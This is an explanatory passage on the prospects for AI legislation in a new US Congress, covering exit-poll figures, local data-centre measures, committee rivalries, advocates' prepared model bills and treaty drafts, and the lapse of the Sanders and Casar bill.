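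Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. This does not clearly show a mandate on AI, because the question combined two subjects. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, and many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills. Ordinary rivalries also persist after an election is won. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special committee on AI to protect their own powers.

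Wiblin doubts that a bill could get enough votes to override a veto without being badly weakened, and guesses that getting them would take another shock at least as big as the summer's. He therefore wants some people to draft excellent laws now, while they have time to think. He expects that right after a disaster, politicians who know little about AI will take over the debate and may want to punish the companies more than to make their systems safe.

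Advocates are better prepared for such a moment than they were in 2023. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) lists CAIP's model bill, ControlAI's draft and MIRI's treaty as ambitious texts that already exist. Advocates also need to know the details of policy, because a campaigner who knows only that AI is dangerous would probably miss problems in a proposal's wording. In one example from the post, some proposals would have the government license independent organisations to test AI systems, but draft wording under discussion would admit only for-profit companies, which could exclude nonprofit testers such as METR.

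Congress had not passed the Sanders and Casar bill by early December. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will have to introduce it again. If another serious incident follows, it should become clearer whether lawmakers use the texts advocates have prepared or write their own in a hurry.
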